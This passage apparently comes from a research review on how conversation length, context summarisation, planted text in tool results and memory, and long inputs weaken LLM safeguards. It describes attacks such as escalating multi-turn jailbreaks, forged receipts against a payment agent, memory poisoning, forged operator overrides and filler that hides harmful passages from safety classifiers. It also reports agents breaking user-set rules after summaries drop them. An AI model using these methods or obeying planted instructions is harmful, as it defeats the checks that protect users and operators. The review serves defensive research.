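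Other researchers have merged conversations into single prompts, with opposite results. In *Speak Out of Turn* (2024), the answers became much less harmful when the team put all the sub-questions in one message. In *M2S* (2025), merging the messages made many models easier to attack. The merging method could explain the difference, because a simple list of questions lacks the framing that a carefully written prompt can add.

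*DailySafe* (2026) tested current models on everyday conversations that involve text and images, then combined each conversation's messages into one request with the same facts, order and goal. Across ten of the models, this changed one of the benchmark's two safety scores by between −2.7 and +6.5 percentage points. Claude Opus 5.5 stayed at about 93%, GPT-6 Sol fell from 92% to 90%, and GPT-5.6 Sol rose from 82% to 87%. For these models, dividing the same information into turns made little difference to the score. The conversations did not involve an attacker who adapts to refusals, so the result is weaker evidence about Crescendo.

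*MultiBreak* (2026), by contrast, found that dialogues of two to six turns succeeded more often than single prompts written for the same harmful goals. The dialogues also combined prompts that seemed harmless alone into working attacks. But the single prompts came from a different attack method, so the difference in success may partly reflect the method rather than the number of turns.

Uchibeke (2026), in *APort Vault*, collected 4,371 attempts from a public contest to trick a simulated bank's payment agent. He replayed them on 14 models, including Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, sending either the attacker's last message alone or the whole sequence. At the levels where the agent could pay some recipients but not others, nearly all of the advantage of sending the whole sequence came from attacks that used forged receipts. At one level, a group of 103 such attempts produced 111 of the 113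 forbidden payments in the multi-turn test.

A forged receipt gives the final request a false history, so it makes sense that this attack would need a conversation. Most other attacks gained little or nothing from the full sequence, even though the test favoured it because the last message alone might refer to things the model had never seen. Uchibeke's company makes the authorisation check that the study evaluates, but this comparison between single messages and full sequences doesn't depend on how well the check works.

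### Adapting to the model's replies

Replaying a fixed sequence of messages leaves out the attacker's ability to adapt to the model's replies. In a live attack, the attacker learns something from each refusal about what the model will accept. This can help even if the earlier messages don't affect the model, as when the attacker rewrites a refused prompt and sends it in a new conversation.

Jain, Hartmann and Li, in *Adaptive Adversaries*, built a test that separates these two effects. Their attacker sees the defender's earlier replies and changes its approach, but the defender receives each message as a fresh interaction, so any success in later rounds must come from adapting or from extra tries. The first message alone succeeded 0% to 1% of the time. Running the same attacker against a defender that remembers the conversation would show what the conversation adds.

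The results also depend on how much searching the attacker is allowed to do. *MT-JailBench* (Zhang, Wei and colleagues, 2026) compared five multi-turn attacks, first with up to 50 exchanges with the target, and then under tighter limits of ten exchanges, three retries per turn and no restarts. The table shows their success rates on GPT-5. The last column applies the tighter limits and counts an attack as successful only if all three of the team's judges agreed that it was.

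| Attack | Up to 50 exchanges | Up to 10 exchanges | Up to 10, all judges agree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chain of Attack | 81.1% | 45.9% | 11.3% |
| Foot-In-The-Door | 71.1% | 65.4% | 7.6% |
| X-Teaming | 56.6% | 31.8% | 25.2% |
| ActorBreaker | 35.2% | 15.1% | 10.7% |
| Crescendo | 24.1% | 24.8% | 18.3% |

Chain of Attack appears more than three times as effective as Crescendo in the first column but less effective in the last. Much of its apparent strength came from a larger search and a lenient judge. Crescendo was no less effective on GPT-5 with a smaller budget, so it didn't depend on a large number of retries there.

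When Zhang and colleagues replaced parts of Crescendo with parts of the other attacks, changing how the messages were written made the most difference. In Crescendo and X-Teaming, the two most successful attacks under the strict conditions, the attacker reads the model's previous reply before writing each message. Adapting to the replies therefore seems to do more than give the attacker extra tries. The team did not give a single-turn attacker the same budget, so its results can't show whether an attacker who adapted across separate conversations would do as well.

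The scoring rule can also hide extra tries. In *SEMA-Auto*, Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026) report two measures. One judges only the final answer, and the other counts a success at any of the first ten turns. The second measure gives the attacker up to ten chances, so a fair single-turn comparison would allow ten prompts. They also point out that automated judges can give different verdicts on the same answer. An attack that stops as soon as its judge reports a success will sometimes stop on an answer that was misjudged, which inflates its score.

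### Turns and tokens

Most of these conversations are short. If the user writes 50 tokens at a time and the model replies with 400, five turns take 2,250 tokens, which would have fit in the context windows of early 2023 models. At that rate, a conversation would need over 220 turns to reach 100,000 tokens. The success of a five-turn attack therefore provides almost no evidence about whether long contexts weaken a model.

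More turns don't always help the attacker either. Against DeepSeek-V4-Flash, Feng and colleagues' attacker succeeded 76.0% of the time in an average of 3.0 turns, while the best attack with a fixed plan succeeded 54.8% of the time in seven turns. They note that continuing after the model has complied may push it back towards refusal. When trained separately against each of four better-defended models, including GPT-5.4 and GPT-6 Astra, the same approach had an average success rate of 59.6%. Short conversations therefore remain a problem for current models, although the average doesn't show how Astra did by itself.

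*David vs. Goliath* (2026) comes closest to separating the effect of extra turns from the effect of extra tokens. One AI agent tried to manipulate another that had access to tools. The researchers trained one attacker to use up to three turns and another to use a single turn with a larger token budget. On the hardest tasks, the best success rate during training was 77.4% for the three-turn attacker and 73.1% for the single-turn attacker. The single-turn attacker settled on messages of about 70 tokens, well under its budget. For that kind of attack, neither extra turns nor extra length helped much.

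Some models seem to become less safe as a conversation goes on. *SafeDialBench* (2025) found that safety scores held steady for three or four turns and then fell sharply, which it attributes to a gradual build-up of unsafe context. But an attack that escalates will usually make its most harmful request late, so scores could fall at that point even if the earlier turns had no effect. To test this, a red team could make the same final request after two turns and after ten, keeping the total number of tokens constant, and then vary the number of tokens while keeping the number of turns constant.

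### Very long conversations

Evidence on conversations of dozens or hundreds of turns comes mostly from developers and concerns vulnerable users more than attackers. In August 2025, on the day it was sued, OpenAI published a post acknowledging that its safeguards "can sometimes be less reliable in long interactions", as AllMind reports. This statement matters because OpenAI can examine far more long conversations than outside researchers can. In the post, OpenAI did not specify how long a conversation has to be or how much less reliable the safeguards become.

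A long conversation can also help a model stay safe, because something a user said earlier may reveal that a later request is dangerous. OpenAI has tried to make its models better at using this context. According to a third-party summary of OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026), safety improved by up to 50% in long-conversation tests about suicide and self-harm, and by 16% in tests about harm to others. OpenAI measured these gains itself, and it is unclear from the summary whether they are relative or in percentage points. If the figures are right, training can reduce at least some of the weakness in long conversations.

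Conversations also get long when a model works on its own for hours. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* describes a model built for long tasks that, during limited internal use, behaved in unwanted ways that OpenAI's existing tests had not revealed. The company paused access and restored it in limited form after building new tests from what it had observed and adding monitoring that looks at the whole sequence of actions. The case shows that a model can pass a developer's usual tests and still fail in longer use, but it isn't evidence about jailbreaks, since no attacker was involved.

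Researchers have published little about deliberate attacks at this length. *Rhea* found that answers to ordinary questions got worse in conversations of more than 60 turns, but a less capable model isn't necessarily easier to jailbreak, as Hadeliya and colleagues' padded agent tasks showed. Most of the attacks in this section ran for ten turns or fewer, so they don't show whether Crescendo would work better or worse after 200 turns of harmless conversation.

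## Attacks planted in documents, tool results and stored memory

An indirect prompt injection reaches an agent through something it reads, such as an email or a code file, and then becomes part of the agent's history. The injected text may survive when the system summarises that history, and it may end up in stored memory, where the agent can retrieve it weeks later during a different task.

Long jobs clearly help this kind of attacker because the agent reads more text from strangers, the user's instruction gets further back in the context, and the harm may come long after the text that caused it. It is much less clear whether a long history makes an agent more likely to obey a given piece of hostile text. There is better evidence that summaries of the history often drop the rules about what the agent must not do.

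### Reaching the hostile text

Suppose one in every 1,000 items that an agent reads contains a working attack. If the agent reads n items, the chance that it meets at least one attack is

1 − (1 − 0.001)^n

The risk is about 1% for 10 items and 22% for 250, the number of 4,000-token steps that fill a million-token window. The rate behind these figures is invented, but the risk grows with the length of the job even if the model handles the last item as well as the first.

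An attack also works only if the agent reaches the hostile text. Rashidi (2026), in *Depth-Dependent Indirect Prompt Injection in Tool-Calling ReAct Agents*, placed an attack in the first, second, third, fourth or fifth tool result across 20 short scenarios. When GPT-4o-mini read the attack, it obeyed in 12 of 18 cases at the first position, 4 of 7 at the second, 2 of 7 at the third and none of the 5 after that. The number of successful attacks fell mostly because the agent finished its task before it reached the later positions. Later text may also have less influence when the agent does read it, but the numbers are too small to be sure.

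Rashidi suggests cleaning only the first tool result, because two-thirds of the successful attacks came from it. That would be a poor rule for long jobs, because the scenarios needed only three tool calls, and an agent that makes hundreds will reach the later results too.

An attack's success also depends on the kind of file it is planted in. In *Where You Inject Matters*, Guo, Liu and colleagues (2026) moved the same hostile text between 36 places that an agent might read during longer tasks, such as emails, code and data files. An agent using GPT-5.4 followed the text 2.6 times as often in a README or TODO file as in a code or data file. People put instructions for developers in README files, so the agent may have learned to expect them there. The pattern differed between agents, and even advanced models acting as red teamers could not reliably pick the most effective place. A red team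 that tests only one kind of file could easily miss the kind that leaves the agent most vulnerable.

*MINE* (Phan, Pham and Nguyen, 2026) varied the length of the document instead. It took 694 questions with short passages and used a language model to expand the text around each answer to about 4,000 words. Existing defences lost either accuracy or security on the longer versions. This is one of the few tests to compare the same attacks at two lengths, but 4,000 words is only about 5,300 tokens, or half a percent of a million-token window.

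Their own defence keeps only the passages closest in meaning to the user's question and to each other, and discards the rest before the model reads anything. It doesn't try to detect attacks. Fixed attacks succeeded at most 3.31% of the time on the long documents, but the rate rose to 23.2% against an attacker who knew the algorithm and its settings. The method suits questions with a clear subject. An agent on an open-ended job may need material that doesn't resemble its instructions, which a filter like this could discard.

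### Five attacks on agents at work

*AgentLAB* (Jiang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tests five types of attack that unfold over many steps. It has 644 cases in 28 simulated environments, including shops, email accounts and team chats.

In *intent hijacking*, a malicious user gradually talks the agent into a harmful task. In *tool chaining*, the user asks for a series of harmless-looking tool calls that together do the harm. The other three types come from material the agent reads. *Objective drifting* gradually changes the agent's goal, for example by slipping praise for a brand into product pages until the agent stops looking for the lowest price. In *task injection*, the attacker adds a task to the user's and invents steps that seem to connect the two. In *memory poisoning*, the attacker plants false preferences or precedents in the agent's memory so that it later does something it would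 normally refuse.

The table shows the attack success rates. The last column is the average of the five.

| Agent | Intent hijacking | Tool chaining | Objective drifting | Task injection | Memory poisoning | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-3 | 78% | 96% | 92% | 93% | 48% | 82% |
| GPT-4o | 74% | 94% | 79% | 80% | 63% | 78% |
| Llama-3.1 | 53% | 90% | 67% | 87% | 35% | 66% |
| GPT-5.1 | 60% | 95% | 74% | 22% | 51% | 60% |
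| Gemini-3 Flash | 46% | 96% | 16% | 43% | 67% | 54% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 27% | 73% | 5% | 0% | 39% | 29% |

The paper gives GPT-5.1 an overall rate of 69.9%, which seems to be a slip, since its five rates average 60.2%.

Task injection never worked on Claude Sonnet 4.5, but the model carried out nearly three-quarters of the tool chains and acted on planted memories 39% of the time. It might be more likely to act on a stranger's text when the text appears as a memory than when it appears in a tool result. The two tests use different tasks, so the comparison is only suggestive.

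Jiang and colleagues also tried four defences designed for single-turn attacks. Against malicious users, they used a safety reminder in the system prompt or Llama Guard, a safety classifier. Against hostile material, they repeated the user's request at every round or used a small classifier that looks for instructions in tool results. The table averages each defence's results over the six agents.

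| Attack | No defence | Safety reminder | Llama Guard | Repeated request | Instruction detector |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intent hijacking | 56% | 24% | 53% | – | – |
| Tool chaining | 91% | 72% | 54% | – | – |
| Objective drifting | 56% | – | – | 33% | 15% |
| Task injection | 54% | – | – | 47% | 12% |
| Memory poisoning | 51% | – | – | 32% | 38% |

The team concludes that single-turn defences are hard to adapt to long attacks. The results support this for tool chaining, where each call looks harmless and the attack still worked more than half the time against the better defence. But the instruction detector stopped most task injections, even though it was built for one-off attacks. It did much worse on memory poisoning, perhaps because a false preference doesn't read like an instruction. The comparison covers only attack success, so it doesn't show how many legitimate tool results the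 detector would block.

### Distance from the user's instruction

The team also compared task injection with a one-off attack, a single message that tells the agent to put the attacker's task first. Task injection, the longer attack, raised the success rate from 2% to 22% on GPT-5.1 and from 63% to 80% on GPT-4o. It made little difference on Gemini-3 Flash and none on Claude Sonnet 4.5.

The longer attack could inject text up to five times, adapted to what the agent did, and gave a more plausible reason for the extra task. Adding turns therefore also added hostile text and attempts, so this result doesn't show that a longer history weakens an agent.

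The repeated-request defence provides a little more evidence about distance, because it keeps the user's request close to the agent's next action. It cut objective drifting from 56% to 33% but task injection only from 54% to 47%. If distance were the main problem, it should have helped a lot against both. The difference makes sense because objective drifting replaces the user's goal, so restating the goal works against it. Task injection leaves the goal in place and adds another task, which the agent has no reason to refuse just because it is reminded of the first.

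A proper test would keep the hostile text and the agent's task the same and vary only the amount of ordinary work between the user's instruction and the attack, say from 10,000 to 900,000 tokens. No published study seems to have done this with a live agent's history. The padding experiments by Hadeliya and colleagues come close, but in them the harmful request came from the user.

The result could go either way. Hostile text has the advantage of being recent when the agent first reads it. But if the agent doesn't act on it at once, further work dilutes it just as it dilutes the user's request.

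### When a summary drops the rules

A long history eventually has to shrink. *Lost in Context Compaction* (2026) gives the usual condition for summarising:

ℓ(H) ≥ α·L

Here ℓ(H) is the length of the history in tokens, L is the model's limit, and α is a fraction that the developer chooses. If α is 0.8, a model with a million-token window works from the full history until it reaches 800,000 tokens, and then from the summary. A larger window should postpone any harm that summarising does, but some developers summarise much earlier to save money. *Governance Decay* (Chen, 2026) cites reports of systems that summarise at 5,000 to 20,000 tokens.

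Chen tested whether agents still follow a rule after their history is summarized. An agent received a rule, such as never to email anyone outside the company, did some routine work, and then got a request that would break the rule. With the full history in view, none of the seven models broke it. After one summary, they broke it 30% of the time. There were no violations in the 90 cases where the summary kept the rule, and the violation rate was 38% when the summary dropped it.

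The violations came from the missing rule, not the shorter context. GLM-5.1 broke the rule 60% of the time when Chen gave it a summary without the rule, and never when he put the rule back into the same summary. *The Missing Boundary* (2026) found the same thing in a separate test. Agents stayed within their limits with either the full history or a summary that kept the limits, but crossed them in 87% of cases when the summary left them out.

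GLM-5.1 also followed the rule throughout an unsummarised history of 5,900 tokens. This suggests that moderate length alone doesn't make the model break the rule, but it doesn't show what would happen at 500,000 tokens.

In Chen's results, both the model that wrote the summary and the agent that acted on it affected how often the agent broke the rules, though Chen argues that only the model writing the summary matters. When GLM-5.1 wrote the summaries, three different agents broke the rules 7% to 13% of the time. When DeepSeek-V4-Flash wrote them, Claude Sonnet 4.6 broke the rules 33% of the time and DeepSeek itself did so 93% of the time.

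Summarising weakens rules that a model has learned in training much less. Violations rose by 50 percentage points for company rules, such as a spending limit, but by only 6 points for actions the models would often refuse anyway, such as disclosing a customer's social security number. A red team that tests only for obviously dangerous actions could therefore conclude that summarising is harmless.

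These tests used short histories and very tight summaries, which probably makes the problem look worse than it is in practice. It was milder in the 44 real sessions covered by *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (2026), where about 81% of the 269 constraints that users had set survived summarising. The summaries lost 6.2% of the requirements for what to build, but 36.8% of the instructions about what to leave alone. An agent can often recover a lost requirement from the half-finished product, but it can't tell from a file that the user said not to touch it.

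Asking a model to keep constraints when it summarises may not be enough. In the same paper's coding benchmark, the summarising prompt explicitly asked for this, but GPT-5.3-Codex dropped all three rules against cheating in 80% of its summaries.

Repeated summaries make this worse. *Context Compaction Theory* (2026) points out that each summary works from the previous one, so it can only lose more information, and that the system writes it before it knows the next request. If each summary has an 80% chance of keeping a rule, the rule survives four summaries only 41% of the time. In Chen's tests, the violation rate rose from zero to 78% over four rounds. *SemaClaw* (2026) adds that these errors go unnoticed because later reasoning builds on the faulty summary without correcting it. A system that can search its earlier windows might recover a lost rule, but only if something prompts it to look.

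### Attacks on the summary

An attacker may be able to make this loss more likely by adding enough text to crowd out the rule or by planting instructions for the summariser. Chen tried a fixed version of each. Neither raised the average violation rate, which was 26% with extra text and 28% with planted instructions, compared with 30% for ordinary summaries with no attacker.

Individual models differed widely from these averages. The rate rose from 0% to 22% for GLM-5.1 with planted instructions and from 4% to 19% for Gemini 3.5 Flash with extra text, but fell from 19% to zero for Claude Sonnet 4.6 under both attacks. When Chen tried several wordings on three models and kept the best for each, the rates reached 65% to 100%. In that test, a long hostile document with no instruction to the summariser had already produced rates of 40% to 85%, so the wording accounts for only part of the effect.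 Chen says the improved attack defeats every model, but tested it on only three of the seven.

The defence keeps the rules outside the material the system summarises and restores them word for word after each summary. This took only about 47 tokens and reduced violations to zero in the main test, with or without the fixed attacks. Agents still completed 99% of the permitted actions, so the restored rules did not make them refuse too much. Putting the rules in the system prompt worked just as well in frameworks that never summarise it, but this doesn't protect rules that arrive later from a user or a policy document.

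An attacker can still forge a message from the operator that cancels the rules. This worked 17% of the time, and 10% of the time after Chen labelled the rules as impossible to override. Both the real rules and the forgery reach the model as text, so he suggests sending genuine updates through a separate channel that text in the context can't imitate.

### Hostile text that outlives the session

These tests check whether the user's rules survive summarization, not whether an attacker's text does. The closest evidence on whether hostile text survives comes from memory systems, which also rewrite what they store.

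In *MemoryDojo*, Yang, Bullwinkel and colleagues (2026) planted one hostile instruction in a tool result during an agent's first session. They then gave the agent a series of ordinary tasks, each in a fresh context, so that only its stored memory carried over. The main test had 93 such series of 3 to 35 sessions each. The table shows the results for GPT-5.6 Luna with five memory systems.

| Memory system | Main form of storage | Stored the attack | Retrieved it in later tasks | Acted on it in later tasks | Series with at least one later success |
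|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A-MEM | Linked notes | 99% | 90% | 21% | 46% |
| Graphiti | Graph of facts | 98% | 33% | 8% | 25% |
| Letta | Several layers | 99% | 65% | 15% | 17% |
| Mem0 | Extracted facts | 61% | 57% | 8% | 15% |
| Memora | Facts linked to past sessions | 98% | 86% | 20% | 39% |

Four of the systems stored nearly every attack, so the large differences arose after storage. Graphiti often kept the full text but returned only short facts that left out the instruction. Even when a system returned the hostile text, the agent acted on it only about a quarter of the time, or less with Mem0.

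An automated attacker then rewrote the text to suit each system. The share of later tasks affected rose to 44% with A-MEM and 46% with Letta, but only to 9% with Graphiti. With the rewritten text, an agent using A-MEM did what the attacker wanted in the first session only 19% of the time, but it did so in at least one later session in 71% of the series. The two rates aren't directly comparable because the later sessions gave the attack several chances, but a red team that stopped after the first session would have missed most of the affected series.

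The attack can also copy itself, because when an agent carries out a planted instruction, the memory system may save a record of that session, which can look like a precedent the next time. With the original wording, about 40% of A-MEM's retrievals of the attack included entries that the system had created or changed after the first session.

In longer series of up to 60 sessions, the attack faded over time in four of the five systems. In the fifth, Letta, the agent still acted on the attack in about 15% of tasks after more than 30 sessions, probably because Letta loads a block of core memory for every task.

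### A fuller memory can protect the agent

Yang and colleagues also came closest to controlling for the length of stored memory. They repeated 31 of the series after filling the memory with about 48 harmless conversations, or roughly 500 messages.

| Memory system | Retrieved the attack, empty memory → filled memory | Acted on it, empty memory → filled memory |
|---|---|---|
| A-MEM | 70% → 38% | 8.2% → 4.7% |
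| Graphiti | 13% → 5% | 2.7% → 1.5% |
| Letta | 56% → 8% | 14.3% → 0% |
| Mem0 | 38% → 19% | 6.4% → 2.6% |
| Memora | 74% → 44% | 8.4% → 5.3% |

The longer history made every system safer because it diluted the attack with harmless records. The systems stored the attack about as often as before, but a memory search returns a limited number of records, so the attack was less likely to be among them.

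Planting the text halfway through a series of sessions, rather than in the first one, also weakened the attack in most systems. The share of later tasks affected fell from 46% to 7% with Letta, but rose slightly with Mem0, from 21% to 25%.

Having many harmless records in memory may not protect an agent much against planted records that closely match its tasks. In *MemMorph*, Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2026) added three records to memories that already held 300 harmless ones, so the planted records made up about 1% of the total. Across ten models and three memory systems, the highest rate at which the agent chose the attacker's preferred tool was 85.9%.

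### Checking records before and after storage

In *MemPoison*, Gao, Xia and colleagues (2026) tested defences for stored memory on 1,227 hand-checked cases and ten models. Some attacks used one plainly false record. Others spread the harm over several records that each looked harmless, a kind of fragment attack carried out over time. In a third group, a record had no effect until a particular situation came up, such as the end-of-month report.

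Without any defence, the planted records changed the agent's answer in the intended way 63% of the time. That rate is far higher than those in *MemoryDojo*, partly because each case ends with a question designed to retrieve the planted records, while Yang and colleagues measured the effect on whatever ordinary tasks came next. Attacks that arrived in tool results or messages from other agents succeeded more often than those in the user's own messages. Memory systems that stored whole chunks of text were the most vulnerable, and those that split text into separate facts were the least.

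The table shows how often the attacks worked with some of the defences.

| Defence | One record | Several records | Dormant record | All attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45% | 52% | 77% | 63% |
| Favouring reliable sources at retrieval | 44% | 17% | 72% | 52% |
| Consistency check before storage | 5% | 23% | 28% | 20% |
| Language-model judge before storage | 12% | 22% | 19% | 18% |
| Several defences combined | 4% | 12% | 14% | 11% |

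None of these defences cost much accuracy on clean tasks, which stayed at about 94%.

Gao and colleagues conclude that checks before storage inherently miss some attacks, because a record may become harmful only when it meets other records or the right situation. The explanation is sensible, but these checks still help. The consistency check cut successful attacks by more than half when they used several records and by nearly two-thirds when they used a dormant one. Checking the origin of records at retrieval did little against single or dormant records, but it was the best individual defence in the table against attacks spread over several. Combining the two kinds of check therefore makes sense.

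The comparison doesn't vary how much legitimate material the memory holds. A fuller memory might be especially good at stopping attacks that need several records, because the agent has to retrieve all of them together. A dormant record needs to be retrieved only once, in the situation the attacker planned for. If an attack needs three records and each has an 80% chance of being retrieved, the agent retrieves all three about half the time. If competition from other records cuts each chance to 50%, that falls to about 13%.

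## How safety classifiers lose harmful content in long inputs

If a product's safety classifier and main model fail independently, the chance that a harmful request gets past both is

P(success) = P(classifier misses the request) × P(model fulfils it)

Suppose the model fulfils 20% of harmful requests at every input length, while the classifier misses 24% of them in short inputs and 75% in long ones. The product's failure rate then rises from about 5% for short inputs to 15% for long ones, but a red team that tested only the model would see no change. The 20% is invented, but the two miss rates are averages from tests of 13 classifiers.

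Many classifiers also have much smaller context windows than the models they protect. *AprielGuard* (Kasundra, Praharaj and colleagues, 2025) reports that Meta's Llama Prompt Guard 2 can read 512 tokens at a time and Llama Guard 2 about 8,000. A service that puts one of these in front of a million-token model has to cut the input short or check it in pieces.

### A harmful passage in neutral text

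Chen, Wu and Hu (2026) tested the 13 classifiers in *LongGuard*. All are open models with 4 billion to 20 billion parameters. The team surrounded each of a set of short passages, which earlier benchmarks had labelled safe or unsafe, with text from Wikipedia. The inputs ran from 256 to 32,768 words, with the passage at the start, at the end or at one of three points between. To keep harmful content out of the filler, the team discarded any Wikipedia text that a group of classifiers had flagged.

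The detection rate for unsafe passages fell by 50 percentage points on average between the shortest and longest inputs. The table shows the rates for seven of the classifiers.

| Classifier | 256 words | 1,024 | 4,096 | 16,384 | 32,768 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-SafeGuard-20B | 84% | 82% | 81% | 79% | 69% |
| PolyGuard-7B | 92% | 89% | 87% | 74% | 50% |
| Qwen3Guard-Gen-8B, strict setting | 88% | 85% | 80% | 63% | 33% |
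| NemotronGuardV2-8B | 64% | 47% | 17% | 22% | 25% |
| LlamaGuard3-8B | 66% | 38% | 26% | 16% | 15% |
| WildGuard-7B | 86% | 76% | 14% | 2% | 0% |
| ShieldGemma-9B | 41% | 22% | 7% | 0% | 0% |

The paper reports 15 sets of results because it tested two of the models at both a strict and a loose setting. In three of them, detection recovered slightly at the longest lengths, although the paper says it fell steadily in all 15.

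Some classifiers fail at lengths that any current chat model could handle easily. LlamaGuard3 lost 28 points by 1,024 words, or about two pages. GPT-OSS-SafeGuard lost only 15 points over the whole range, so the failure isn't inevitable. It is the largest of the 13 classifiers and reasons before giving a verdict. But two other reasoning classifiers lost 44 and 63 points, so reasoning alone doesn't explain its result.

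Most of the classifiers became more likely to label any input safe as inputs got longer. In 11 of the 15 sets of results, they passed more harmless inputs at 32,768 words than at 256, and ShieldGemma passed every input at the two longest lengths in the table. Others often failed to give a readable verdict. At 32,768 words, this happened in about 40% of WildGuard's outputs and 36% of NemotronGuardV3's, and the team counted these as errors. A service that blocked every input without a readable verdict would stop more attacks than the table suggests, but it would also block many harmless documents.

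Average detection by six of the classifiers still fell by 33 to 41 points when the filler was real conversations, computer code or Chinese text instead of Wikipedia text. The longest inputs, though, were only about 43,000 tokens, or roughly 4% of a million-token window.

### Dilution and length

Adding filler makes an input longer and also makes the harmful passage a smaller part of it. To separate the two effects, the team built a second set of inputs in which the harmful passage repeats until it fills the whole length. These inputs contain no filler, so any fall in detection should come from length.

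Average detection fell from 76.0% to 25.1% with neutral filler, and from 85.4% to 67.5% with repetition. Length alone therefore seems to lower detection by about 18 points, and dilution accounts for roughly two-thirds of the 51-point fall with filler.

Repetition is an imperfect control because a text that repeats one passage hundreds of times looks suspicious in itself. In Cloudflare's *Adversarial deception* (2026), some models were more likely to flag malicious code when it contained 1,000 misleading comments than when it contained a few. If the classifiers reacted the same way, the test understates how much length hurts detection.

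Many-shot prompts also contain little harmless text, yet the six classifiers caught 93% of them at about 4,000 words and only 39% at about 64,000. PolyGuard and Qwen3Guard caught nearly all of them, so most of the drop came from the other four. One of those, YuFeng-XGuard, gave no readable verdict on 88% of the many-shot prompts. Chen and colleagues attribute this to the examples hijacking the classifier's output. A classifier built on a language model also learns from examples in its context, so an attack aimed at the main model can disable the classifier too.

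### From attention to verdict

The six classifiers produce their verdicts at the last token of the input. The team then measured the share of that token's attention that went to the harmful passage, averaged over all heads and layers. As inputs grew 128 times longer, this share fell by a factor of 3.0 to 5.1.

That drop is much smaller than the factor of 128 that would result if a classifier spread its attention evenly. In the earlier attention-share example, where relevant tokens score 5 points higher than filler, a hundredfold increase in filler cut the share by a factor of about 13. The formula can produce a smaller drop if the harmful passage scores higher than that, and some heads do seem to distinguish it from filler very well. In each classifier, 5% of the heads supplied between 28% and 52% of the attention on the passage.

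Safety training appears to have strengthened these heads. At 32,768 words, the most selective heads in each classifier gave the passage 1.8 to 5.3 times as much attention as those in the general model it came from. The set of most selective heads changed much less, so the training mostly amplified an existing ability.

The next step is the score. The verdict depends on

margin = score("unsafe") − score("safe")

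and the classifier flags the input when the margin is positive. If these are the only two possible answers, the probability of "unsafe" is 1 / (1 + e^(−margin)). A fall in the margin from 2 to −1, for example, would cut that probability from 88% to 27% and reverse the verdict. With neutral filler, the average margin shrank in all six classifiers. With repetition, it showed no general decline.

After the team controlled for length, attention was still correlated with margin (partial correlation 0.65), and margin with detection (0.83). These figures come from 48 combinations of model and length, but only six models, and the team doesn't claim that they prove cause and effect.

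Two experiments come closer to showing a cause. On inputs of 8,192 words or more, the team hid the filler so that the classifiers could see only the harmful passage, and detection rose from 47.8% to 70.2%. When the team showed an equal amount of filler instead, the classifiers still flagged 24.0% of the inputs. This suggests that shortening the input helps only if the harmful passage stays in it, and that some apparent detections in long inputs are reactions to the filler rather than to the harmful passage.

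In the other experiment, the team multiplied the selective heads' attention to the passage by eight. This raised detection by 6.4 points, while the same change to randomly chosen heads did not help. The selective heads therefore contribute to the verdict, but restoring their attention reverses only a small part of the drop in detection.

### Examples that are too short

A detector can also fail on long inputs because its reference examples are short. *Auditing and Adapting kNNGuard for Long-Context Prompts* (Ronchetti, 2026) reports this failure in kNNGuard, a detector that needs no training. kNNGuard passes the input through a language model and compares the model's internal state at the last token with the states for 100 reference examples, half allowed and half forbidden. The score depends on which examples are closest.

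Ronchetti measured the chance that a harmful input scores higher than a harmless one, where 0.5 is no better than guessing. With reference examples of up to 256 tokens, this part of kNNGuard achieved 0.742 on short inputs but 0.554 on inputs over 1,000 tokens. Longer reference examples raised the long-input result to 0.722. He then read the internal state at every 256th token and averaged the two highest scores, which raised the result to 0.828.

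More than half of the improvement thus came from matching the lengths. This need not conflict with the evidence for dilution, because the two tests used different kinds of text. The beginning, middle and end of Ronchetti's long inputs revealed harm about equally well, so there was little harmless text to dilute the harmful content. Dilution would probably matter more in an input with one harmful sentence among thousands. His audit covered two models with about 4 billion parameters each and inputs of up to about 6,500 tokens.

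Training on long examples should help if short ones are part of the problem. The software company ServiceNow trained AprielGuard, an 8-billion-parameter classifier, on inputs of up to 32,000 tokens. Kasundra and colleagues tested it on 282 reports, conversations and other documents of 8,000 to 32,000 tokens, with harmful material inserted into about half. AprielGuard detected 96% of the unsafe content and wrongly flagged 1% of the safe documents.

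This is far better than most results in *LongGuard*, but these documents may have been easier. The team didn't run other classifiers on them or test short versions. Written reasoning cut the classifier's detection of unsafe content to 78% here, although it made a difference of only about two points on public benchmarks. A developer who chose the reasoning mode based on short tests would not have seen this loss.

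Google DeepMind found the same problem in detectors for its commercial model, Gemini (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, 2026). The detectors were *probes*, small classifiers that read the main model's internal activity and so need little extra computation. Existing designs did badly when inputs went from short to long. New designs handled long inputs, but they also needed varied training data to work across the conditions of real use. Google DeepMind now uses probes in Gemini. There seem to be no public tests of the classifiers on other leading products at a million tokens.

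### Where the passage is and what surrounds it

In *LongGuard*, classifiers found harmful passages in users' prompts more easily at the start or end than in the middle. The difference grew from about 7 points at 256 words to 31 at 16,384. In models' answers, passages at the start were the easiest to find at every length.

This partly works against Shah's filler attack. Llama-3.1-8B was least likely to refuse when the request came first, but the start is also one of the easiest places for a classifier to find it. Filler on the same subject as the request also weakened that model's refusals, but nearly all the classifiers detected 2 to 4 points more of the harmful passages in related text than in random text. Chen and colleagues suggest that related text keeps the classifier sensitive to the subject.

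A prompt that works well against the model may work less well against the classifier. The classifier is most likely to miss harmful content in the middle of a long input, but some models also lose track of requests there, which offers some protection. That protection is likely to weaken as models get better at retrieval.

### Malicious code in large files

Cloudflare, which runs a large internet network and sells security services, studied the problem using 100 scripts from its own platform that it knew to be malicious or abusive. It asked seven general-purpose language models to judge them, in 18,400 calls. The models flagged nearly all the scripts under 500 kilobytes but only 12% to 18% of those over 3 megabytes. Most of the text in the large files was harmless library code.

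Cloudflare attributes the fall to dilution and to files that didn't fit in the context window. The models' limits ranged from 376 kilobytes to 2.8 megabytes, so none could read a complete file of over 3 megabytes. The researchers shortened 47 of the scripts to make them fit, which may have removed the malicious code from some of them. The report says models also missed malicious code that was within their limits, but it gives no separate detection rate for those cases.

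The large files were also different programs from the small ones, not padded versions of them, so they may have been harder to judge for reasons other than length. The test contained no harmless scripts, so a model that flagged everything would have scored perfectly. The study is good evidence that reviewers miss malicious code in very large files, but weak evidence about how much of the failure comes from dilution.

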